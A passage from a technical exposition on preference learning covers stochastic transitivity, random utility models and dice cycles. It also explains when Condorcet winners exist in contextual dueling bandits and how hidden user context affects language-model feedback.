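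These buyers could be following an ordinary rule. Suppose the cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and car 1 is the most comfortable and car 4 the least. Buyers nearly always choose the more economical car if it goes at least 10 kilometres further, and otherwise they compare comfort. Fuel then decides between cars 2 and 4, while comfort decides between cars 1 and 3. Shah and colleagues show that the misfit can persist as the number of items grows, because for any number from four upwards, some strongly transitive matrices remain at least a fixed average squared distance from every common-link model.

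One score per action can therefore represent only preferences that satisfy strong transitivity. For any others, no function that rises with a's score and falls with b's can give the probability that a beats b. The ordered table violates strong transitivity, since A beats C with probability 0.55 and the condition requires at least 0.95. It just meets the moderate condition, which requires at least 0.55.

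The triple 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 is weakly transitive but not moderately transitive. Its majorities follow the ranking A, B, C, but A is preferred to B with probability 0.9 and to C, the lowest-ranked action, with probability only 0.6.

Moderate and strong transitivity are much more restrictive than weak transitivity. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and the three majorities all differ in size, their sizes can be ordered in six ways. Weak transitivity allows all six, moderate transitivity excludes the two in which the majority for A over C is the smallest, and strong transitivity allows only the two in which it is the largest. He and Natenzon calculate that with five actions, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the orders that weak transitivity allows, and that this fraction goes to zero as the number of actions grows.

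### A gap in value divided by a distance

In an old story that He and Natenzon retell, a child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child would immediately take it over the first bicycle, but still can't decide between it and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony just as readily.

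The moderate utility model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, can describe this child:

f(x, a, b) = F((u(a) − u(b)) / d(a, b)).

Here u(a) is the value of a, and d(a, b) measures how different a and b are. The two bicycles are very close together, so a small gap in value makes the preference nearly certain. The pony is far from both, so the same gap hardly moves the probability from 1/2. The distance d has to be a metric, which means that it is zero only between an action and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going from a to c directly is never longer than going through b (the triangle inequality).

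The triangle inequality is what makes the model moderately transitive. Suppose u(a) ≥ u(b) ≥ u(c). The gap from a to c is the sum of the two smaller gaps, while d(a, c) is at most the sum of the two smaller distances. So the ratio for a and c is at least

((u(a) − u(b)) + (u(b) − u(c))) / (d(a, b) + d(b, c)),

which is a weighted average of the other two ratios and can't be below the smaller one. Since F is increasing, a beats c at least as often as the less frequent of the other two wins.

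Halff proved this direction, and He and Natenzon proved the converse by constructing values and distances for any moderately transitive table. They let u be an action's place in the majority ranking, counting from the bottom. For two actions that are not tied, the distance is the gap in places times a factor, which is a large constant plus a small amount that is bigger for closer contests. Dividing the gap by the distance leaves one over this factor, so closer contests get smaller ratios, as required. The triangle inequality holds for most triples because the constant is large, and for the rest because the table is moderately transitive.

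Their definition of moderate transitivity is slightly stricter than the one above. It requires a to beat c strictly more often than the smaller of the two probabilities, unless all three are equal. The ordered table meets the looser definition but not this one. Its probabilities of 0.55, 0.95 and 0.55 would make the distance from A to C longer than the route through B, so no moderate utility model can fit it exactly. If A's chance against C were 0.56, one could. Values of 6, 1 and 0, a distance of 40 from A to each of the others, and a distance of 0.6 between B and C, with the normal curve as F, give 0.55, 0.95 and 0.56 to two decimal places. He and Natenzon note that the two definitions can't be distinguished using any finite dataset.

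Thurstone's model with correlated Gaussian utilities also has this form. In his law of comparative judgment, F is the normal curve, u(a) is the mean of Ua, and d(a, b) is the standard deviation of Ua − Ub. That standard deviation is a metric unless two utilities always differ by the same amount. The triangle inequality holds because the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. So Gaussian utilities can't produce a cycle, whatever their variances and correlations, but they can break strong transitivity. The earlier Case III example breaks it, with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.76 for the two steps and 0.74 overall.

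A divided population can produce the same pattern as difficult comparisons, so d does not necessarily measure difficulty. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. These choices violate strong transitivity, which could happen because KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare. But the same percentages would arise without any difficulty if 58% of people ranked the snacks KitKat, M&M's, fruit; 3% ranked them KitKat, fruit, M&M's; 23% ranked them fruit, KitKat, M&M's; and 16% ranked them fruit, M&M's, KitKat.

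### Random utilities can cycle

In a general random utility model, each action draws a utility at random and the higher draw wins. The draws can have any joint distribution. It might seem that comparing numbers could never lead to a cycle, but three dice are enough to show otherwise. Each has three equally likely faces:

- die A: 2, 4, 9
- die B: 1, 6, 8
- die C: 3, 5, 7

Rolling die A against die B has nine equally likely results. A's 9 beats all three of B's faces, and its 2 and 4 each beat only the 1, so A wins five times in nine. B's 8 beats all three of C's faces and its 6 beats two, so B also beats C five times in nine. C's 7 and 5 each beat A's 2 and 4, and its 3 beats the 2, for five wins in nine against A. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, even though all three dice average 5.

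Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, use a more extreme set, the four Efron dice, in which each die beats the next with probability 2/3. They also prove that cycles are impossible in generalized Thurstone models, where every utility is a fixed score plus independent, identically distributed noise, if the scores all differ. These models are also strongly transitive because every pair shares the same link function.

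Neither half of that noise condition is enough by itself. The dice are independent, but their distributions differ. The three voters behind the cyclic table give identical distributions without independence. If each voter's first choice has a utility of 3, the second 2 and the third 1, then for a voter drawn at random, every action is equally likely to have a utility of 1, 2 or 3, but the preferences still cycle.

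Papers on learning from comparisons sometimes omit this condition. In *ANACONDA*, for example, Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) write that any preference matrix based on a random utility model respects a total ordering. The dice are a counterexample. The Case III example shows that the stronger claim, that all random utility models are strongly transitive, is false even for Gaussian utilities. Both claims are true if "random utility model" means scores plus independent, identically distributed noise, as it often does in machine learning. The slip does not affect Kleine Buening and Saha's main result, because they assume a Condorcet winner directly.

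Economists care about the distinction for a separate reason. Many of them treat any random utility model as a description of a rational person, but Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, object that choices that fit such a model can violate even weak transitivity. They imagine a politician who tosses a coin before stating each opinion and then speaks as either a staunch Republican or a committed socialist. This politician fits a random utility model perfectly, but few people would call the behaviour rational.

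Random utility models and the transitive classes overlap, but neither contains the other. Random utilities can produce the cyclic table, which isn't weakly transitive. They can't produce every weakly transitive triple, such as one with probabilities of 0.9 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, at least 80% must hold both preferences and therefore prefer A to C. He and Natenzon construct moderately transitive probabilities over six options that can't come from any population of consistent rankings. In their example, no ranking can contain more than one of three particular pairwise preferences, so the probabilities of the three could sum to at most 1, but they sum to nearly 3/2.

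Giving each action several numbers instead of one is another way to allow cycles, but it makes the model harder to fit. Bradley–Terry and Case V have concave log-likelihoods, so a fitting algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the best fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that if a model gives each action a vector of parameters and computes f from the two vectors, it can't have a concave log-likelihood and also represent a cycle.

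To prove the theorem, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and let m be the average of their three vectors. The average of the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A) is (m, m). If the logarithm of f were concave, f(m, m) would be at least the geometric mean of the three winning probabilities, and that mean is above 1/2. But the complement rule makes f(m, m) exactly 1/2. The theorem does not apply to a table with a separate parameter for each pair, because the table's parameters belong to pairs and not to actions.

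### How much data each condition saves

The conditions also differ in how much they help a learner. Shah and colleagues consider a learner that estimates the whole preference matrix for n items after seeing each pair compared once. They measure error as the average squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities. The next table shows how the best possible method's error on the hardest matrix in each class changes as n grows.

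| Assumption | Smallest achievable error | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A known, well-behaved link | proportional to 1/n | maximum likelihood |
| Strong transitivity | between 1/n and (log n)²/n, up to constants | least squares over all orderings |
| Moderate or weak transitivity | stays above a constant | none does better |

Strong transitivity allows far more matrices than any one link function does, but estimates under it are less accurate by at most a logarithmic factor. This is because the items have an order in which the probabilities rise along every row and fall down every column, so each comparison gives information about neighbouring entries.

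The least-squares method is hard to compute because it has to search over n! possible orderings, and Shah and colleagues suspect that no fast algorithm can carry it out. A simpler method, which discards the small singular values of the matrix of results, is fast, but its error shrinks only as 1/√n. If every preference probability is at least a fixed distance from 1/2, a polynomial-time algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of the best rate. Shah and colleagues could not include this algorithm in their simulations because its running time grows as a very high power of n.

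With moderate transitivity, the saving disappears. To show this, Shah and colleagues number the n items from best to worst and tell the learner the order. An odd-numbered item beats a later even-numbered one with some unknown probability between 1/2 and 1, and every other pair is tied at 1/2. Suppose item j lies between an odd item i and a later even item k. If j is odd, i ties with j, and if j is even, j ties with k. Either way, the smaller of the probabilities that i beats j and that j beats k is 1/2, so moderate transitivity requires only that i beat k at least half the time. At least n²/8 of the probabilities can therefore vary independently, and the learner sees the outcome of one comparison for each.

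Such matrices can still be learned. If the learner compares every pair k times, the observed proportions have an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), without any assumption about transitivity. Shah and colleagues also consider a learner who compares only a random fraction p of the pairs. Under strong transitivity, the smallest achievable error is then about 1/(pn), again up to logarithmic factors, so keeping the error fixed takes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to n, the number of items. Under moderate or weak transitivity, it takes a number proportional to n².

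Rastogi and colleagues found a similar divide when testing whether two groups have the same preferences. With at least two comparisons per pair from each group, assuming moderate or weak transitivity does not make the smallest detectable difference shrink at a faster rate. Their lower bounds do not rule out a better test under strong transitivity or common link functions. However, they also give evidence that no fast algorithm could do much better under strong transitivity with one comparison per pair.

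These rates are for estimating every probability in the matrix. To identify an action that beats all the others, we only need to know whether it beats each of the other K − 1 actions with probability above 1/2. If there are no ties, weak transitivity is enough to guarantee that such an action exists.

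## What is a Condorcet winner when the best action depends on context?

Each context has its own preference matrix, so an action that wins in one context may lose in another. A learner can look for a winning action in each context, or compare whole policies and look for one that beats every other on average across contexts. Both approaches lead to the same policies if the learner observes everything that preferences depend on and can choose its action freely in response. These conditions often fail because the learner doesn't observe who the user is or has to choose one action for everybody.

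### A winner in every context

Das and colleagues define the winner context by context. For every x there must be an action a*(x) with

f(x, a*(x), b) ≥ 1/2 for every action b available in x.

This is the pointwise definition. It compares actions only within a single context, so the best reply to a request for a joke does not affect which reply is best for a question about tax.

The sign ≥ makes a*(x) a weak winner. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) uses the strict version, which requires more than 1/2. A context can have only one strict winner, because two would each have to beat the other more than half the time. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two actions and sees which one wins. Most work on these problems assumes that a Condorcet winner exists, according to *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling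 Bandits* (2026).

A context can have several weak winners, and any two of them tie. But an action that ties with a weak winner is not always a weak winner. Suppose A ties with B, A beats C, and C beats B. Then A is the only weak winner, because B loses to C. There is no strict winner, because A only ties with B.

The weak version suits language models because many responses are nearly identical. If two replies differ by one comma and no judge prefers either, neither can be a strict winner, but both can be weak winners. If each of 20 prompts has two weak winners, about a million different policies choose a weak winner for every prompt. All of them are correct, and they all tie with each other.

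*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) also uses the weak version. It lets the preference matrix change between rounds but assumes that the same action wins in every round. If each round is a context, this is much more restrictive than the pointwise definition, which lets the winner change between contexts.

### Letting policies compete

Dudík and colleagues treat each policy as an action in a larger contest between policies. One of their examples is web search, where the context describes the query or the user and the actions are candidate rankings of documents. The search engine can show a mixture of two rankings and use the user's response to judge which ranking was better.

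To compare two policies π and ρ, draw a context at random, let each policy choose its action, and hold one comparison between the two actions. The win rate of π against ρ is

W(π, ρ) = E_x[f(x, π(x), ρ(x))],

where E_x is the average over contexts. The complement rule still holds, so W(π, ρ) + W(ρ, π) = 1, and the win rates form a preference matrix with a row and a column for each policy. (Dudík and colleagues average margins instead of probabilities, which gives the same winners.) The learner chooses from a policy class, such as all decision trees of a certain size. A policy-level Condorcet winner is a policy in the class whose win rate against every other policy in the class is at least 1/2, or above 1/2 in the strict version.

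Unlike the pointwise definition, this one depends on how common each context is. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 in an ordinary context, and B beats A with probability 0.9 in an unusual one. Suppose also that the class contains only "always A" and "always B". If the unusual context comes up 10% of the time, "always A" has a win rate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. If it comes up 25% of the time, the win rate falls to 0.475 and "always B" becomes the winner. In both cases, the pointwise winner is A in the ordinary context and B in the unusual one.

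### When the two definitions agree

Suppose that every context has a weak winner a*(x) and that the class contains the policy π* that plays it. Then for any policy ρ,

W(π*, ρ) = E_x[f(x, a*(x), ρ(x))] ≥ 1/2,

because every term in the average is at least 1/2. So π* beats or ties every other policy, however common each context is. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, simply call π* the optimal policy when every context has a Condorcet winner.

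The converse needs more assumptions. Suppose there are finitely many contexts, each has positive probability, and the class contains every policy. Let π be a policy that beats or ties all the others. If π(x₀) were not a weak winner in some context x₀, some action b would beat it there. Let ρ copy π everywhere except in x₀, where it plays b. The two policies tie in every other context, since f(x, a, a) = 1/2. Writing p for the probability of x₀, we get

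W(π, ρ) = 1/2 − p × (f(x₀, b, π(x₀)) − 1/2),

which is below 1/2. This contradicts the choice of π, so π must play a weak winner in every context. Under the same assumptions, a policy is a strict policy-level winner exactly when it plays a strict winner in every context.

The converse fails if some contexts have zero probability, because a policy can play anything there without changing its win rates. It can also fail if the policy class doesn't contain ρ. In the example with the unusual context, "always A" can be the Condorcet winner in its class even though A loses 90% of the time in that context. The class doesn't include the policy that would beat it, which plays A in the ordinary context and B in the unusual one.

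When the class contains every policy, one context without a winner rules out a policy-level winner. If each of 1,000 contexts independently had a 99% chance of having a winner, the chance that all of them had one would be about 1 in 23,000. About 990 of them would still have a winner, so the pointwise definition is more informative here.

Dudík and colleagues doubt that one policy in a large and diverse class will beat all the others, and this calculation supports their doubt. But if every context has a winner, adding policies until the class contains π* creates a policy-level winner, so the size of the class isn't an obstacle by itself. When no policy-level winner exists, they propose a random mixture of policies, called a von Neumann winner.

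### Three types of user

Preferences can form a cycle overall even when every context has a clear favourite. Suppose there is one prompt and three equally common types of user, with the same rankings as the three voters behind the cyclic table (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B). Each user always answers according to their ranking. If the context includes the user's type, the strict winners are A for type 1, B for type 2 and C for type 3.

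Each entry in the next table is the row policy's win rate against the column policy.

| | Always A | Always B | Always C | Each type's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Always B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Always C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Each type's favourite | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The policy that gives each type its favourite has a win rate of (1 + 1 + 1/2)/3 = 5/6 against "always A", because it wins with types 2 and 3 and ties with type 1. Without it, only the constant policies are left, and they form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3.

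There can be no winning policy for two reasons. First, the learner may see the user's type but have a policy class that contains only constant policies. Every context then has a strict winner, but the class has none. Second, the learner may not see the type, so the context is only the prompt. The preference matrix for that context is then the cyclic table, so there is no pointwise winner either.

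Pásztor and colleagues allow the types to have different population shares, α₁, α₂ and α₃. "Always A" then beats "always B" with probability 1 − α₂, "always B" beats "always C" with probability 1 − α₃, and "always C" beats "always A" with probability 1 − α₁. These preferences form a cycle when all three probabilities are above 1/2, which happens exactly when each type makes up less than half the population. With shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, A becomes the Condorcet winner for the prompt, although 40% of users prefer something else.

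Hiding the type from the learner has the same effect as averaging preferences over types. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) lets each round have its own preference matrix, which the learner never sees, and defines the preference function as the average matrix given the context. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the learned model. This could be the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful or the more harmless reply.

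Averaging can also produce a winner that is nobody's favourite. Suppose we add a reply D that all three types rank second. D beats A with types 2 and 3, B with types 1 and 3, and C with types 1 and 2, so it beats each with probability 2/3 and is the strict Condorcet winner for the prompt. But every user prefers one of the other replies to D, so a policy that gives each type its favourite beats "always D" every time. The existence of a Condorcet winner therefore doesn't show that the context contains everything it should.

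### The prompt alone, or the prompt and the user

In the standard setup that Halpern and colleagues describe, the context is the prompt alone. Their definition of a prompt can include the dialogue so far, so it may reveal part of the user's type, such as being a first-year student. Often the prompt contains no such clue. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a software engineer and a beginner need different answers to the same programming question, as do a doctor and a patient who ask the same medical question.

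Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the risk with an imaginary chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their pooled feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts those who depend on it. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and that income alone determines preference. If the context is only the prompt, leaving the grant out is preferred with probability 0.8, so it is a strict Condorcet winner. If the context also includes income, mentioning the grant is the winner for the 20% with low incomes.

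One remedy is to make the user part of the context, so that f(x, a, b) becomes f(x, u, a, b) for user u. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) conditions the preference probability on the user and assumes that each user has a Bradley–Terry reward, so with finitely many replies, every user has at least one weak winner for every prompt. But the model cannot represent a user whose own preferences are cyclic.

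Including the user also requires far more data. For ten replies to one prompt, a single matrix has 45 free probabilities, while separate matrices for 1,000 users have 45,000. The dataset must also record which answers came from the same person. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) calls this information "persistent annotator identity" and notes that averaging over the hidden context discards it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a result that, under some conditions, the best single policy for everyone is the one with the highest average reward across user types, but finding it may still require knowing each annotator's identity or type.

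Knowing the user doesn't help much when everyone has to share one action. Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, give the examples of a restaurant's discounted dish of the week and the background music in a workplace. They assume that each user has a strict Condorcet winner. An action's score for a user is twice the probability that it beats that user's winner, so the winner itself scores 1. A policy may randomise, and its value is the product of the users' expected scores, which is zero if any user's expected score is zero.

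With one user of each of the three types, any mixture of A, B and C gives an average score of 1/3, so "always A" and an even mixture have the same average. The product of the users' scores is zero for "always A" and highest for the even mixture. In simulations with ten users and ten actions, Ahmed and Ghasemi's explore-then-commit algorithm, which maximises the product, gave the worst-off user about 50% more than algorithms that maximise the sum, while the average user got about 3% less.

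A weakness of their score, though, is that it compares each action only with the user's favourite, so for users who always follow their ranking, second place scores no higher than last. The compromise reply D would score zero with everyone.

### The worst context or the average one

When a policy doesn't play a winner in every context, researchers measure how far it falls short in different ways. Das and colleagues measure the shortfall in the worst context, while Dudík and colleagues compare the policy with the strongest single opponent in the policy class, averaged over contexts. Saha and Krishnamurthy also average over contexts, but let the opponent pick its best action in each one. The next table applies the three measures to "always A" in the example with three types, expressing each as the amount by which a probability exceeds 1/2. In the table, the context includes the type, and the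 policy class contains only constant policies.

| Measure | Shortfall of π | "Always A" |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest policy in the class | max over ρ of W(ρ, π), minus 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Strongest action in each context, averaged | E_x[max over b of f(x, b, π(x))], minus 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Worst context | max over x and b of f(x, b, π(x)), minus 1/2 | 1/2 |

The values never decrease from one row to the next, because an opponent that adapts to each context does at least as well as any fixed policy, and an average can't exceed its largest term. If the class contains every policy, the first two measures are equal.

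An action's strongest opponent in a context may not be the Condorcet winner. In the ordered table, C loses to the winner, A, with probability 0.55 and to B with probability 0.95, so its shortfall is 0.05 against A but 0.45 against B. Das and colleagues define the shortfall using the strongest opponent, but their proof bounds only the gap to the winner. With a latent reward, the two shortfalls are equal because the action with the highest reward is both the Condorcet winner and the strongest opponent.

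Saha and Krishnamurthy note that a learner can always shrink its average shortfall against a fixed policy class towards zero, even if its model of preferences is wrong. Doing the same against the strongest action in each context is a stricter goal and requires realizability, meaning that the true preference function lies in the class the learner searches.

Das and colleagues give an example in which judging a learner by its worst context and judging it by its average over contexts lead to opposite conclusions. There are N equally likely contexts with two actions each, and the same action is better in all of them. Labels follow a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is linear in two features. The feature difference between the two actions is the same in N − 1 contexts but points in another direction in the remaining one. A learner that samples far fewer than N contexts at random will probably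 miss that context, and what it learns from the others makes it choose the wrong action there.

With N = 10,000 and 100 comparisons, this happens with probability at least 0.98. The better action wins with probability 0.9999, so the worst-context shortfall is 0.4999, nearly the maximum, while the average shortfall is only 0.00005. The learner gets the odd context wrong because the other contexts are a misleading guide to it, not because it is rarer than they are.

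A small worst-context shortfall is a stronger guarantee than a small average shortfall because it holds however often each context comes up. Developers who don't know what users will ask, or who must avoid serious failures on unusual requests, have good reason to want it. But the worst-context measure gives a very rare prompt as much weight as the most common one, and no developer can test every possible prompt. The average is easier to estimate from ordinary use, but it can hide a serious failure that affects few people.

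If the definition of context averages out a failure, neither measure can detect it. In the Pell Grant example, a chatbot that omits the grant has a shortfall of zero on both measures if the context is only the prompt, but if the context also includes income, its average shortfall is 0.1 and its worst-context shortfall is 0.5.

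## When does a Condorcet winner exist?

The complement rule doesn't guarantee that a context has a Condorcet winner for the learner to find. Some assumptions that do guarantee one restrict the preference function, while others restrict the rankings of the people whose preferences it represents. If people's rankings are random, one can instead calculate the probability that a winner exists, which ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1 depending on how the rankings are distributed.

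### Rewards, transitivity and Gaussian utilities

In a context with finitely many actions, if f comes from a latent reward through an increasing link F, an action with the highest reward is a Condorcet winner. Its reward is at least as high as any opponent's, and F(0) = 1/2, so it beats or ties every other action. It is a strict winner if no other action has the same reward.

Weak stochastic transitivity is enough to guarantee a Condorcet winner without a latent reward, even if there are ties. Suppose we start with any action as champion, compare it with the others one at a time, and replace it whenever a challenger beats it. Each new champion beats the old one, so by transitivity it also beats or ties every action the old one beat or tied. After K − 1 comparisons, the champion therefore beats or ties every other action. In the cyclic table, the final champion is not a Condorcet winner. If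 A starts, it beats B and then loses to C, but C would have lost to B.

Thurstone's model with Gaussian utilities always has a winner too, even if the utilities are correlated and have different variances. By the law of comparative judgment, action a beats or ties action b exactly when a's mean utility is at least as high as b's. The action with the highest mean is therefore a winner, and the variances and correlations affect only the size of its majorities. This argument works for any random utilities whose differences are symmetric around the difference in means. It fails for the three dice that beat each other in a cycle, because the differences between their rolls are not symmetric.

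### Opinions along a line

Suppose the possible replies to a question differ only in length. Each user has an ideal length and, when two replies are both too short or both too long, prefers the one closer to that ideal. Rankings like these are single-peaked. If five users have ideals of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words, the 200-word reply is the Condorcet winner. The users with ideals of 200, 400 and 800 prefer it to any shorter reply, and those with ideals of 50, 100 and 200 prefer it to any longer one.

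The same argument works for any group. At least half the users have ideals at or above the median, and at least half at or below it, so the median ideal beats or ties every alternative. With an odd number of users, it beats every alternative. The economist Duncan Black published this result, the median voter theorem, in 1948. The theorem holds regardless of how users compare a reply that is too short with one that is too long.

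*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) surveys the many similar conditions that followed. Suitable conditions rule out majority cycles even if nobody knows the order of the options, but many voting algorithms that rely on such a condition need that order as input.

*Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition that Amartya Sen found in 1966. For a given set of permitted rankings, majorities are transitive in every odd-sized group that uses only those rankings if and only if any three actions include one that is never ranked first, never ranked second, or never ranked last among the three. Single-peaked rankings meet this condition because the middle one of any three actions is never ranked last.

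The three voters behind the cyclic table violate Sen's condition, since A, B and C each come first once, second once and last once. The population behind the ordered table meets it because nobody ranks A, the blunt answer, second, and that alone rules out a cycle. Its rankings are still not single-peaked, since every action is some people's last choice.

Single-peakedness is a strong assumption when there are many actions. Of the 3,628,800 possible rankings of ten actions, only 512 are single-peaked along a given line. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) checked for it in benchmark results, treating metrics such as accuracy and speed as the voters and language models as the options. They combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of three to six metrics and tested each combination on the 57 subjects of the MMLU test. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations, the rankings were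 single-peaked in every subject. One of the failures was in formal logic, where GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 the fastest and GPT-3.5 the most concise, and the three full rankings formed the same cycle as the three voters. Because the voters in this study are metrics, these counts are weak evidence of how often human judges are single-peaked.

A winner can also exist when the options lie on a branching tree instead of a line. In a star, for example, a compromise reply D is at the centre and more specialised replies are at the ends of the branches. Each user ranks D first or second, because every path between branches passes through D. A specialised reply can then beat D only if more than half of the users rank it first, in which case it beats every other reply too. Otherwise D beats or ties all the others. Faliszewski and colleagues note that with an odd number of voters,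 single-peaked rankings on any tree guarantee a winner but not transitive majorities.

### A winner above a cycle

The three user types discussed earlier, who all rank D second, fit the star, and D wins even though A, B and C form a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with much closer contests, where each table entry is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
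|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y3 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| y4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Here y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, so no reward can match all the majorities. But y4 beats all three, so it is a strict Condorcet winner. If the goal is only to pick the best response, the cycle among the other three doesn't matter.

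The converse holds for finitely many actions. If there is no winner, even a weak one, there must be a cycle. Since every action loses to another, we can start with any action, move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on without stopping. With finitely many actions, this chain must eventually return to one it has already visited.

### Infinitely many actions

With infinitely many actions, even a latent reward doesn't guarantee a winner, because there may be no highest reward. For example, if action j has reward −1/j for j = 1, 2, 3, …, each action loses to the next with probability above 1/2. Under Bradley–Terry, later actions are still near-winners. Action 100, for instance, loses to any opponent with probability at most 0.5025. If action j has reward j instead, every action loses to the one ten places later with probability 0.99995, so there isn't even a near-winner.

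A continuous reward must have a maximum if the actions form a closed and bounded set in ordinary space. These conditions don't guarantee a Condorcet winner when users disagree. Suppose the actions are all the points of a triangle, including its edges, and each of three users prefers points closer to a different corner. For any point, the nearest point on a side that does not contain it is closer to both of that side's corners, so two users prefer that nearest point. Every point therefore loses to another with probability 2/3, although each user has a continuous reward and a clear favourite.

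### Random majorities and random rankings

The simplest random model decides every pair by an independent toss of a fair coin. A given action wins all K − 1 of its contests with probability 1/2^(K−1). Two actions can't both do this, so the probability that some action does is

K / 2^(K−1).

If each pairwise majority is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is 3/4 for three actions, 1/2 for four and about 2% for ten. With ten actions, the probability that the majorities form a complete ranking is about one in ten million.

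But the coin model describes voters poorly, because majorities that come from the same rankings are not independent. Suppose three voters each choose one of the six rankings of A, B and C uniformly at random, a model social choice theorists call impartial culture. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each of these three preferences needs at least two supporters, which makes at least six in total. A voter can hold at most two of the three preferences, so each must hold exactly two, and the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB must each belong to one voter. There are 6 ways to assign these rankings and 6 more for the reverse cycle, out of 6³ = 216 possibilities. The probability of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or about 5.6%, compared with 25% for coin tosses.

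With very many voters, the probability of a cycle among three actions rises to 8.8%. A's margins against B and C are then approximately Gaussian with a correlation of 1/3. The correlation is positive because an action that does well against one opponent tends to rank highly. A beats both B and C with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), about 0.304. The same holds for each of the three actions, and only one can be the winner, so a winner exists with three times that probability, or 91.2%. The same method gives the last column of the next table.

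| Actions | Winner with independent coin tosses | Winner with uniform rankings and very many voters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 91% |
| 5 | 31% | 75% |
| 10 | 2% | 51% |
| 100 | practically never | 9% |

The last column also falls to zero as the number of actions K grows, but slowly. Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, proves that it reaches zero in the limit when the number of voters grows much faster than K⁴. The probability is then at most of order 1/K, apart from slowly growing factors and an error that shrinks as the number of voters grows.

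Sauermann (2022) proves in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* that, for an odd number of independent voters, a winner is least likely when each voter picks at random among the K rotations of a single ranking of K actions, such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. With three voters and 10,000 actions, a winner exists about 0.03% of the time under these rotations, compared with a little under 3% for uniform rankings, which some earlier writers thought were the worst case. The rotation preferences are far from evenly balanced, since each voter prefers an action to the next one in the rotation with probability (K − 1)/K.

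### Few labelers and many responses

For language models, there may be few labelers but an enormous number K of possible responses. Sauermann found the exact rate at which the probability of a Condorcet winner falls as K grows, assuming uniformly random rankings. With three labelers, the probability is about 2.78/√K, as Robert May had already shown in 1971. With any fixed odd number 2k − 1 of labelers, it is proportional to K^(−(k−1)/k).

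A rough calculation for one response and three labelers explains the rate. Let x, y and z be the shares of the other responses that each labeler prefers to it. Another response beats it if at least two labelers prefer that response, which has probability about xy + xz + yz when the shares are small. To beat all K − 1 rivals, the response needs this probability to be about 1/K or less, so all three shares have to be about 1/√K or less. This happens with probability about K^(−3/2), and since any of the K responses could be the winner, the probability that one exists is about K^(−1/2).

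With m labelers, it takes ⌈m/2⌉ of them, or m/2 rounded up, to deny a response a majority, and the same reasoning gives

K^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉).

The exponent is −1/2 for three labelers, −1 for four and −2/3 for five. A Condorcet winner is less likely with an even number of labelers because a tie also prevents a strict win. Liu and colleagues prove this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for any fixed number of three or more labelers. Their proof also covers some populations that favour certain responses.

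They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂K), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so cycles become almost certain as K grows. With three labelers and uniform rankings, if we divide 300 responses into 100 separate groups of three, each group forms a cycle with probability 1/18, independently of the others. The probability that no group forms a cycle is therefore (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. Cycles like these needn't prevent a winner, as the example of y4 shows, so the result on winners needs a separate proof.

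### What the weights are attached to

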